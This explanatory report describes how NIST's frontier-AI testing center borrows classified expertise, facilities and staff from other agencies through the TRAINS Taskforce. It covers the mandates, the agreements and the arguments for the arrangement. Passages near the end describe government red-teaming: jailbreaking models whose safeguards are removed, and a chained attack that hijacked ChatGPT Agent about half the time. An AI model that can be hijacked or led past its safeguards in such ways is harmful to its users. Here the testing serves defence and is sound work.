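# How NIST borrows other agencies' classified expertise to test AI models

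## What a classified AI test requires and what NIST lacked

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency, part of the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its scientists calibrate instruments, produce reference materials and help industry write technical standards, but it does not regulate. Since late 2023 it has also housed the government's civilian office for testing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of that testing examines whether a model could help someone make a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon, or break into a defended computer network. The people who know most about those subjects work elsewhere in government, and much of their knowledge is classified. In November 2024 the office founded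 the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group whose members lend it expertise and equipment.

The office opened as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "The center" refers to the office under all three names.

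NIST took on this work because of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. NIST listed its resulting tasks as writing benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, drafting guidelines for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system do something dangerous), and working with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help provide test environments. NIST had already published a voluntary guide for companies, the AI Risk Management Framework, and the White House's budget for fiscal year 2025 presented the new institute as the way to put that guide into practice. NIST had a century of experience in working out how to test new technologies reliably, but it had no particular reason to have people who knew which of a model's answers would alarm a weapons designer.

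### Why some tests have to be secret

A good test of an AI model's weapons knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge. To find out whether a model can get past the step that usually defeats amateurs, an examiner has to write a question about that step and an answer key that explains how to get past it. Anyone who steals the test learns which step is hard and how to do it. A question that draws on intelligence about a foreign program also reveals what the United States knows about that program.

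The results are sensitive too. If they show that one commercial model answers most of the hard questions while its competitors fail, an adversary could learn from them which model to buy, copy or steal. The tests also raise a diplomatic concern. In its October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI, the White House asked for safeguards to keep outsiders from mistaking chemical and biological evaluations for work on offensive weapons.

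Four sets of rules follow from this, and each one costs time.

The first requirement concerns people. Executive Order 13526, of 2009, sorts national security information into three levels according to the harm a leak could do: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, lets a person see material up to one of those levels. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which covers intelligence sources and methods, requires separate approval. Job notices write a Top Secret clearance with SCI access as "TS/SCI". To see a particular file, a clearance holder must also have a need-to-know, which means that someone responsible for the information has decided that the holder's official duties require it.

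The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a separate category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials that go into them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Other information becomes classified only when an authorized official decides it should be, but Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists until the government removes it from the category. The Department of Energy grants its own clearances for it, called L and Q, of which Q is the higher. A Top Secret clearance from another department does not by itself give access to Restricted Data.

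Places and computers need approval as well. People may read SCI only in a room that a security authority has inspected and accredited, usually called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). These rooms have controls on entry, sound and electronic devices. A computer that handles secrets needs its own accreditation. In a report on computer security at NIST, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2002) gave the standard definition of accreditation as management's formal authorization for a system to operate, "including an explicit acceptance of risk." An AI company that wants to hold classified material on its premises must follow a parallel set of rules, the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which sets protection requirements for contractors and requires their cleared staff to report certain activities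 to the government.

### The five inputs, and one test from start to finish

A classified AI test needs five inputs:

1. **Expert knowledge**: someone who knows what a dangerous answer looks like.
2. **Cleared people**: staff with the right clearance and a need-to-know, including those who only run the software.
3. **Approved facilities and computers**: accredited rooms, and inside them machines powerful enough to run a frontier model.
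4. **Access to the model**: usually before release, often in a version without the safety filters that the public version has.
5. **Money**: for all of the above, repeatedly, because new models keep arriving.

An imaginary test illustrates how these fit together. Suppose the government wants to know whether an unreleased model could help a foreign state with a difficult part of a nuclear weapons program.

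A cleared physicist at one of the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories writes the question and the answer key. She works on an accredited computer because, under the Atomic Energy Act, her text may be Restricted Data as soon as she types it. A cleared colleague trained in classification checks the marking. An outsider could write a plausible nuclear question from textbooks, but would not know whether it was the right one to ask.

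The test also requires access to the model and computers approved for classified work. Commercial models normally run on the developer's servers, and users send text to them over the internet, but the physicist cannot send a classified question that way. So the developer either gives the laboratory a copy of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) or runs the model inside a cloud service that the government has accredited for secrets. The weights are the company's most valuable property, and it will want contract terms and security assurances before handing them over. The White House memorandum told the Department of Energy to build "technical and legal tooling" for moving proprietary models into its test facilities quickly and securely.

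The person who then runs the test needs a clearance, even if he knows no physics, because he can see the questions and answers. The White House wanted the department to test each model largely as it arrived and, where appropriate, again after fine-tuning (extra training on selected examples), since a hostile government that obtained the weights could fine-tune it too. Doing both multiplies the computing time, and the department had to finish its initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, so money and machines set the limit at this stage.

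The physicist, or someone with similar expertise, grades the answers. Grading is difficult because a model can describe flawed engineering fluently and confidently, and it can also give a correct answer that differs from the key. Software can do some of the grading, and the memorandum asked for automated evaluations, but the software needs the key, so it has to run inside the same accredited system.

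Finally, someone must be allowed to read the results. The memorandum required agencies to share evaluation results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the protections for classified information. A reader at the center therefore needs a clearance, a need-to-know and an approved room to read them in. The developer's engineers, who could fix the problem, may have none of these. They might receive only a sentence or two that a classification officer has agreed to release.

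NIST is suited to only a small part of this sequence. It can negotiate access with the developer and contribute general testing methods, such as how to decide how many questions are enough and how to keep a grader from being fooled. Another agency's staff do the rest of a nuclear test in that agency's buildings.

### What NIST had in 2024

NIST's expertise is fairly well documented because it describes its laboratories to Congress every year. In its budget submission for fiscal year 2025, NIST (2024) counted 2,552 positions in its laboratory programs and requested a base budget of $787.3 million for them. Some of their work is relevant to classified AI testing. NIST runs a research reactor that supplies neutrons to more than 2,500 researchers a year. Its chemists and biologists make reference materials and develop measurement methods for threat detection, and its computer scientists, with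 a cybersecurity and privacy budget of $96.8 million, produce publicly available security frameworks. These skills are in measurement and defense, and the laboratories' stated goals do not include work on weapon design, foreign weapons programs or offensive hacking.

The White House apparently saw the same gap, or at least divided the work along it. Its October 2024 memorandum put Commerce, acting through the institute, in charge of voluntary unclassified testing before release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. It assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, had 120 days to develop classified tests of offensive cyber capability. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy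 responsible for nuclear weapons, had the same 120 days to seek a nuclear and radiological testing capability that could use Restricted Data. The schedule for chemical and biological threats was slower, with a roadmap for future classified evaluations due within 210 days, followed by a pilot project at the Department of Energy to supply the facilities.

This division shows what the institute was assigned to do, but not whether NIST had cleared staff or secure rooms. The law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) accurately describes the assignment as unclassified testing that did not extend to nuclear risk. NIST has dealt with intelligence agencies for decades. The Computer Security Act of 1987, for example, required it to draw on the NSA's technical advice when writing security standards for unclassified federal systems.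 It would be surprising if no one at NIST held a clearance in 2024, but how many did, at what level, and whether any of them worked on AI is not publicly known.

The best evidence about people with security clearances comes from later job advertisements. On February 3, 2026, the center advertised for an expert in hacking techniques (NIST, *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist*, 2026). In the full notice, NIST wrote that the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence" and that applicants must therefore hold a current TS/SCI clearance. It set the same condition in a 2026 notice for a biologist to lead evaluations of language models on the chemical and biological security team. It listed no clearance requirement for an evaluator of specialized biological AI models, whose duties were to assemble benchmarks, build software and work out the statistics.

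By early 2026 the center wanted its own people who could read intelligence, so it was not relying entirely on partners for that. It was unwilling to hire a good candidate and wait for a clearance investigation, which fits a team with little slack. The posts also suggest how the center could divide its labor, with a few cleared specialists who know what the threat looks like and uncleared colleagues who build the tests. Neither of the two notices that required TS/SCI, the credential for intelligence reports, mentioned a Department of Energy clearance, as one would expect if nuclear testing stayed at that department. None of this shows that the center could run a classified test. Reading a secret report requires access to an approved room, and the notices do not identify whose room the staff would use.

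Public evidence on whether NIST had secure rooms and classified computers is even thinner, and consists mostly of what budget documents leave out. The justification for the center's expansion in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* itemizes 34 new posts, including two senior cyber offense specialists, and puts the money toward rapid testing and published evaluations. The breakdown includes equipment, contracts and utilities but nothing under "lands and structures", and no line names a classified network or a secure room. In *NIST Budget Update*, their June slides for NIST's advisory committee, Gates and Szakal (2026) listed the agency's main building projects for the year as automation of a laboratory building, heating and ventilation, roofs, elevators and emergency repairs, with no mention of secure rooms. These omissions at most suggest that NIST lacked such facilities,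 because a SCIF can be a modest conversion of an existing office, the Commerce Department could pay for one from another account, and an agency might prefer not to advertise it.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that in 2017 NIST employed about 3,500 federal staff and hosted about 4,000 associates, including guest researchers, and that assessments in 2015 had found problems with its security culture. GAO's undercover agents tried 15 times in 2017 to get into the campuses in Maryland and Colorado and succeeded every time, a member of Congress told a hearing, according to Federal Times' *NIST fails physical security test*. The break-ins help to explain why a security agency might hesitate to send its secrets there, but they happened seven years before the taskforce existed and concern the campuses in general. A properly accredited room has its own locks and guards, regardless of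 security elsewhere on campus.

NIST was strongest on access to models. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release, and two months later the memorandum made it the government's main point of contact for AI developers. That access was voluntary, and getting a model onto a classified computer took a further step. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that by May 2026 the center had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allowed for testing in classified environments and for model versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

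NIST was short of money when the institute was starting up. Its director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee in May 2024 that budget cuts had forced the agency to freeze hiring (American Institute of Physics, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, 2024). NIST's June 2024 budget slides show a request for $47.7 million more for AI research, standards and testing, including the institute (NIST, 2024). This was part of a proposed increase in the laboratory budget from $857.2 million to $975 million, but Congress left that budget at $857.2 million. The memorandum could not make up the difference, because only Congress can fund the tasks a president assigns.

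NIST's shortages of weapons expertise and money are documented, but its lack of clearances and secure rooms is a reasonable inference from how tasks were assigned.

### What NIST could test without secrets

Much AI testing needs no clearance, and such testing remains the center's official job. NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, defines the center's mandate as leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security.

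The usual method is the proxy test, which measures harmless or already public knowledge and skills that should rise and fall with the dangerous ones. For biology and chemistry, that can mean difficult questions about legitimate laboratory work, such as how to rescue a failed experiment, on the theory that a model that can't help a legitimate researcher won't be much help to someone trying to cause harm. The best-known public question set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of 2024, covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and excludes material judged too sensitive to publish. For hacking, testers use capture-the-flag exercises, in which they hide a string of text in a deliberately vulnerable system and see whether the model can break in and find it. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the center's cyber team runs both automated and human-assisted evaluations of vulnerability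 research and exploit development.

Proxy tests are convenient, outsiders can check them, other laboratories can repeat them, and the developer can see which questions its model got right. They are also good at ruling out dangerous capabilities. If a model cannot do undergraduate radiochemistry, evaluators can conclude without a weapons physicist that it will not design a warhead.

Public tests become less useful as models improve. Once a model does well on all of them, testers can't tell from its score whether it has only absorbed the textbooks or can also work out what they leave out, which is the ability that matters. Published questions also leak into training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Capture-the-flag exercises usually have one planted flaw and no defenders, while a real target has alert staff and may have no flaw. The people who know most about real intrusions work in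 agencies that do not publish that knowledge. This is presumably why the center wanted a cleared hacker to keep its scenarios realistic. NIST listed checking frontier models "against realistic cyber targets" among the duties.

The lack of classified knowledge matters most in grading. An uncleared examiner who gets a detailed, novel and confident answer about a weapon cannot tell whether it is a breakthrough or nonsense, and may raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Nuclear answers raise a second problem, because the Department of Energy has long held that a private person can create Restricted Data by working something out from public sources. Courts have done little to test that reading. The one famous case, the government's 1979 attempt to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, ended without a ruling on appeal. If the department is right, a NIST examiner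 who got a correct answer from a chatbot might be holding classified information on an unclassified computer, with no one nearby permitted to confirm it.

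## How the TRAINS Taskforce was set up and who joined

An examiner who lacks classified expertise needs help from another agency. The president first determined which agencies had to help and by when. Between 2023 and 2025, two presidents issued three documents on the subject, which differed greatly in authority.

### Three mandates

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, gave the largest testing job to the Department of Energy. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the energy secretary 270 days to plan tools and testbeds (facilities for repeatable tests) for evaluating AI models. The tools had to cover, at a minimum, model outputs that might represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats.

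Biden's order also directed Commerce to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their own red-team tests, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to acquire. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the basis for compulsory reports. After that, the center depended on what companies agreed to show it.

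The instructions on classified tests came a year after the order and were much more specific. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, set each agency a deadline in days for its share of the work. Counted from October 24, 2024, when he signed it, the calendar looked like this:

| Domain | Agency | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
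| Cyber | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Develop rapid classified tests of models' offensive cyber capability | February 21, 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy, mainly through NNSA | Seek to develop rapid testing, classified and unclassified | February 21, 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy | Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model | April 22, 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy | Send the president a first annual assessment, with any corrective action it recommends | July 21, 2025 |
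| Chemical and biological | Energy, Homeland Security and the center, consulting Defense | Write a roadmap for future classified evaluations | May 22, 2025 |
| Chemical and biological | Energy | Set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests | July 21, 2025 |

All of these dates fell after Biden left office on January 20, 2025. The memorandum was separate from the executive order, so revoking the order did not in itself cancel the memorandum. But a new administration had to carry out a schedule it had not written.

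The assignments were also uneven. Biden ordered the NSA to develop its tests, but the Department of Energy had only to "seek to develop" its own. He gave no agency the standing job of running classified tests for chemical and biological weapons. Energy was to provide a pilot, and the Department of Homeland Security was to advise on which tests were feasible and what the results meant. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* describes a broader role for the department, which includes coordinating chemical and biological assessments across the government. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which may contain other assignments.

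The institute itself had 180 days to run preliminary tests, if companies cooperated, on at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, and whether they behaved maliciously without human direction. The institute was also the main channel for telling a developer that any agency had found its model could seriously harm public safety, so a partner agency with a worrying secret result would normally have to go through the institute to get a company to act on it.

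The third document, the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 23, 2025, kept the center in the lead. *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, highlighted the plan's emphasis on national security evaluations led by the center, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center would carry them out in partnership with the developers. The rest of the plan involved the same set of partners. The White House asked Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the center and the National Science Foundation to organize a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for vulnerabilities, according to the annotated text from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. It also put Defense, Homeland Security and the center in charge of helping companies guard their models against theft.

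The plan was less binding than the memorandum, however. It was not an executive order and, as Breaking Defense pointed out, it only recommended actions. It set no deadlines for the center's evaluations and did not divide the domains among agencies as Biden had. It mattered mainly because it showed that the administration that had scrapped Biden's order had decided to keep the testing office he created, along with its leading role.

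### The founding members and what each could lend

The institute announced the taskforce on November 20, 2024, four weeks after the memorandum and two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that the institute's future was uncertain because Trump intended to repeal the order under which it had been created.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced that the institute would chair the taskforce and that members would develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, conduct joint national security risk assessments, and run joint red-teaming exercises. NIST did not say how many of each to expect, or when. The announced subjects included critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as weapons of mass destruction and hacking. If the taskforce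 has a written charter, it is not public.

Each member was to lend its "unique subject matter expertise, technical infrastructure, and resources". Of the five inputs to a classified test, the expertise corresponds to expert knowledge, and the infrastructure to approved facilities and computers. "Resources" could mean money or staff, but NIST gave no figure. The descriptions below cover what each member could lend, judging by its ordinary work.

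The Department of Energy could lend the taskforce the most. Its *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) named ten of the department's seventeen national laboratories as members: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design and maintain American nuclear weapons for the NNSA, so they could lend expert knowledge, cleared people and accredited computers. Among the other seven, Oak Ridge and Argonne have some of the government's largest supercomputers. Berkeley's research is unclassified, so it could help with methods but contribute little to a secret test.

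Member laboratories also did not necessarily send weapons experts. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) named two representatives: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who led its work on AI literacy, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI. Neither job, as described, was in weapons, but both people are reasonable choices for a group that designs evaluations, and they could presumably consult the laboratory's nuclear and chemical specialists.

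The announcement named two Defense Department bodies. The NSA could supply secure networks for testing and people who know how real intrusions work, nearly all of whom had security clearances. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI, knew less about weapons, but it could explain which military tasks a model might plausibly improve and had experience getting commercial software onto classified systems.

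Homeland Security's cyber agency, CISA, helps the operators of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure defend themselves. It would mainly contribute knowledge of which systems are exposed and what an attack on them would do. Homeland Security itself could add intelligence on biological and chemical threats, which Biden had already told it to supply. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, could judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen was scientifically sound. Most of its work is open, so it offered biological knowledge more than staff with security clearances or secure rooms.

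The center supplied general testing methods and, through its agreements with developers, access to the models. No member publicly promised money. The CIA and the FBI were not listed as members, although the CIA collects intelligence on foreign weapons programs and the FBI investigates attempts to build such weapons in the United States.

### How one agency borrows from another

Chairing a taskforce does not give an agency control over the other members' staff or equipment. Congress funds each agency for its own purposes, and an agency can break the law by spending that money on another agency's work. Federal agencies have three common ways to share resources.

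A memorandum of understanding records what each side intends to do. It is quick to sign because it usually isn't legally binding and doesn't transfer money.

A reimbursable agreement is closer to a purchase. Under the Economy Act of 1932, one agency can order work from another and pay what the work costs. The Department of Energy's laboratories do a lot of work for other departments this way. The paying agency can specify the work and the delivery date, which an agency relying on goodwill cannot do.

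In a staff detail, an employee works at another agency for a fixed period while staying on the home agency's payroll. The borrowing agency normally reimburses the salary, though GAO has accepted details without reimbursement when the work also serves the lending agency's mission. Details are an obvious way to bring a specialist with a security clearance into the center. According to the CNAS text, the 2025 plan recommended a talent exchange to speed up details, but its examples were data scientists and software engineers, not the people the center lacked.

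Details are also limited in this case because most national laboratory employees work for the contractors that operate the laboratories for the Department of Energy, so they are not federal employees. A NIST manager who wants a week of a Los Alamos physicist's time has to go through the department and the laboratory's operating contract.

One agreement of this kind is public in full, and it predates the taskforce. Officials signed the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with Commerce in July and August 2024. Locascio, NIST's director, signed last, on August 22. The two departments had planned to announce the agreement within 30 days, but they announced it on October 30, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). That was six days after Biden signed his memorandum on AI.

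Under the agreement, Commerce leads the negotiations with AI companies and obtains the models for both departments. In return, Energy agrees to tell Commerce about its available testing resources, including supercomputers and classified cloud systems, and to make its "best effort within existing processes" when Commerce asks to use those systems. At the time, Energy's laboratories operated four of the ten fastest supercomputers in the world. The departments divide the tests much as in Biden's later memorandum, except that Energy also does its own chemical and biological evaluations, both classified and unclassified.

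The terms are narrower for classified work. Commerce staff can learn about the classified cloud systems only if they have the right clearance and a need-to-know. Under the same conditions, and where Energy considers it necessary and appropriate, Energy will "read in" (formally brief) Commerce staff on classified "outcomes and conclusions". That wording covers results but does not guarantee access to the questions or answer keys, which the center's statisticians would need to check whether a test was any good.

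The agreement's general provisions make it weak. It creates no legally binding obligations, either side can leave with 30 days' notice, and it expires after five years, in August 2029. Each department pays its own costs and supervises its own people, and no "exchange of funds, reimbursement, or manpower" is allowed under the agreement itself. Laboratory staff take part at the direction of Energy or the NNSA, and NIST is to deal with the laboratories through Energy's program offices. So if the center wants a laboratory to write a new set of nuclear questions, Energy has to agree that the job is worth doing and find the money.

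A separate reimbursable agreement could solve that problem, but none between the center and a laboratory is public, and neither is any memorandum with the NSA, Homeland Security or NIH on the taskforce's work. This is weak evidence that none exists, because agencies seldom publish such documents and an agreement with the NSA might itself be classified. NIST has listed a later memorandum between the center and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, but that agency was not one of the taskforce's founding members. In August 2026 NIST signed another memorandum, with Energy's Office of Science. *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts* (Bennet, 2026) describes it as support for the Genesis Mission, a White House program to use AI to speed up science and engineering. The two projects NIST announced under it concern drone manufacturing and the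 defense of infrastructure against cyberattacks, and neither involves testing frontier models for dangerous knowledge.

### Membership and developer agreements up to May 2026

Sixteen months after its founding, the taskforce had much the same members as at the start. NIST (2026) listed them in slides for its advisory committee on March 27, 2026 as the center, Homeland Security with CISA, Energy, the Department of War (the administration's name for Defense), the NSA and NIH. The taskforce's stated goals were to make the collaboration work, use members' expertise in evaluations and, in a slight change, distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". By that description, the partner agencies would use the results as well as supply the tests.

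On May 4, 2026, NIST added a note to its original announcement that the taskforce had continued to expand and now included participants from more than 10 agencies, which it did not name. The growth may be real, but the figure is hard to compare with the list shown five weeks earlier. That list had six entries, or seven with CISA counted separately, and also counting the military's AI office and the NNSA as agencies would bring the total close to ten without anyone new joining. "Participants" is also a looser word than "members", so the count could include an agency that sent one person to a meeting.

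The center's agreements with AI companies, which give the partners models to test, are better documented. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, were memoranda of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By March 2026 the center had three with frontier developers and one with its UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute. NIST's slides show that a memorandum with a developer gives the center access to models and lets it share results confidentially so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The developer also waives its terms of service, which would otherwise forbid testers to "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into ignoring its safety training.

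The center also gets private benchmarks and proprietary data from organizations outside government, such as RAND, the evaluation group METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. They share these under data transfer agreements and cooperative research agreements (a standard contract between federal laboratories and private partners). This gives the center some biological expertise that does not depend on another agency's cooperation, but it does not replace classified knowledge of foreign weapons programs, which private groups cannot share freely.

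The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, the day after the note about membership. NIST added in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the 2025 plan. Meta was not among the five companies, so SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* slightly overstated participation when it concluded that every major American frontier laboratory now took part.

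The term most useful to the partner agencies supported tests in classified environments. But it only gives consent in advance, and NIST did not report any classified tests under the agreements. NIST did not publish the agreements either, and *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a 2026 newsletter article, noted that the administration had disclosed no details of their terms. It is therefore not known whether a company has to hand over its model's weights or can run the model itself on an accredited cloud, or whose secure facilities the testers would use.

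The same article mistakenly described the taskforce as new and as the body that would evaluate the models. The taskforce was eighteen months old, and according to NIST's announcement, the center conducts the evaluations. Evaluators from across government "may participate" and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The phrase "may participate" would be accurate whether NSA specialists had sat in on every test or on none. NIST also reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, but did not say how many had involved anyone from a partner agency.

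## The case for a civilian center that borrows

Two administrations that agreed on little else in AI policy used the same basic design for the center. A small civilian office deals with the companies and maintains testing methods, while other agencies supply the weapons knowledge. When the institute founded the taskforce in November 2024, Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said in NIST's announcement that the institute would lead by "centralizing the top-notch national security and AI expertise that exists across government." Her successor, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he removed the word "safety" from the office's name but kept the design. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, from June 2025, made the center industry's main point of contact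 in government and directed it to coordinate its evaluations with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. By March 2026 NIST was calling it "a central hub" for model testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI also stayed. A spokesperson told Axios that their partnerships, which began under Biden, were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Microsoft signed an agreement in May 2026 and published a statement supporting joint testing with governments.

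None of these people is neutral. The officials are defending their own office, and the companies get free expert testing from an agency that cannot penalize them. Nor has any of them set out the whole case in one place; it is scattered across press releases, company blog posts and two OpenAI policy papers. Think tanks have also defended the center, but their arguments don't settle whether it should borrow expertise. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* urged the Trump administration and Congress to continue the institute's scientific and technical work, an argument that would apply equally if the institute hired all its weapons experts itself.

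### The experts already work for the government

The simplest argument for borrowing is that the government already employs the people the center needs. Microsoft wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that testing for national security risks "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments", because the center, its British counterpart and the agencies they work with have expertise that nobody else has. CNAS (2025) also wrote, in a November report on AI risk, that the private sector lacks national security expertise.

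Copying that expertise would be slow. To have its own nuclear examiners, a center would need to recruit from the small number of people who have worked on weapons, most of them at three laboratories, and each hire would leave the weapons program a person short. The examiners' knowledge would also go out of date. Someone who left Los Alamos five years ago has not seen the latest intelligence on foreign programs, and the center would have to go back to the agencies it was trying to do without to keep that person current. Cost is another obstacle, since the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in Independent en Español, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

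The experts the center borrows may not be available when it needs them. A weapons physicist has a full-time job, and her managers are responsible for the nuclear stockpile, not for the center's testing schedule. The center could gain some independence without copying a whole laboratory. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposed an enlarged center, built from the one inside NIST, that would develop and operate its own platforms for testing dangerous capabilities. The center's job notices for cleared specialists suggest that its managers saw some need for in-house knowledge.

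Supporters' answer is to have the president order the agencies to lend. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the fullest proposal from any company with an agreement, called on the White House to coordinate staff and resources for the center. Departments would have to "immediately make available personnel and data" on cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under the proposal, the center could use its own classified computers, another agency's or a commercial provider's, so long as it had access.

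Directing the agencies to lend their expertise would probably get more help than relying on goodwill. But anyone who proposes this concedes a good deal, since the directive would be unnecessary if the taskforce's existing arrangements were enough.

### One door for the companies

At an awards ceremony in May 2025, Lutnick argued for a single point of contact, saying "You want a place to go" to have someone check whether a model is safe (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Two months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had asked the White House for "a single, efficient 'front door' to the federal government", overseen by Commerce, that would draw on expertise from all the national security agencies. It suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute for the job.

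A civilian center that borrows expertise lets a developer negotiate access to its model once. A new general-purpose model may be relevant to hacking, nuclear weapons, chemistry and biology. Without such a center, its developer could face separate talks with the NSA, the Department of Energy and Homeland Security, each with its own lawyers and its own views on who may hold the weights. For example, under the 2024 agreement between Commerce and Energy, Commerce obtains the models for both departments.

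OpenAI wanted more than a convenient point of contact with the government. Its proposal would also have given participating companies liability protection, relief from state AI laws, and an easier path to government contracts. A company could support that package without caring much which department ran the point of contact.

Companies also deal directly with other parts of government. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI had presented its product to federal agencies and to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By then Anthropic had offered Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public because of its hacking ability, to around 40 organizations, at least two of them in the federal government.

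The center's claim to be the single point of contact for AI developers has also come under pressure from inside the administration. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, some national security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate frontier models before release, while Commerce was building its civilian partnerships. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior center officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the center. A developer that wanted a decision that autumn might reasonably have been unsure which office to approach.

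Defenders of the hub can reply that a product briefing is not a test, and that companies still save work by negotiating tests with a single partner, even if they talk to other agencies about other things. OpenAI's 2026 paper also proposed strengthening the chair by having the director report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. Both points are fair. But the saving would matter most to a start-up with no Washington office, and the five frontier developers known to have signed can all afford several legal teams.

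### A tester that neither regulates nor spies

At the same ceremony, Lutnick said of AI, "We're not going to regulate it." Supporters see this as a practical advantage because a good test depends on what the developer is willing to share.

Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave American and British government testers versions of its models with no protections, along with descriptions of how its safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses and the specific requests its policies prohibited. The testers could also see the scores that its filters assigned to each attempt. One attack they developed led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only the flaw that attack exposed.

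A regulator could use such material as evidence against the company. An intelligence agency could use it to spy, since an unrepaired flaw in a product that foreigners use is a way into their computers. Lutnick did not make that second point, but most corporate lawyers would think of it. The center has no enforcement powers and no intelligence targets, so it has good reason to report flaws quickly. In July 2025, its staff found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

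That is good evidence that companies trust the center, but weaker evidence that they would have refused anyone else. Anthropic let NNSA staff spend a year attacking its models in a secure environment, and the NNSA, though part of a civilian department, is far from a neutral measurement office.

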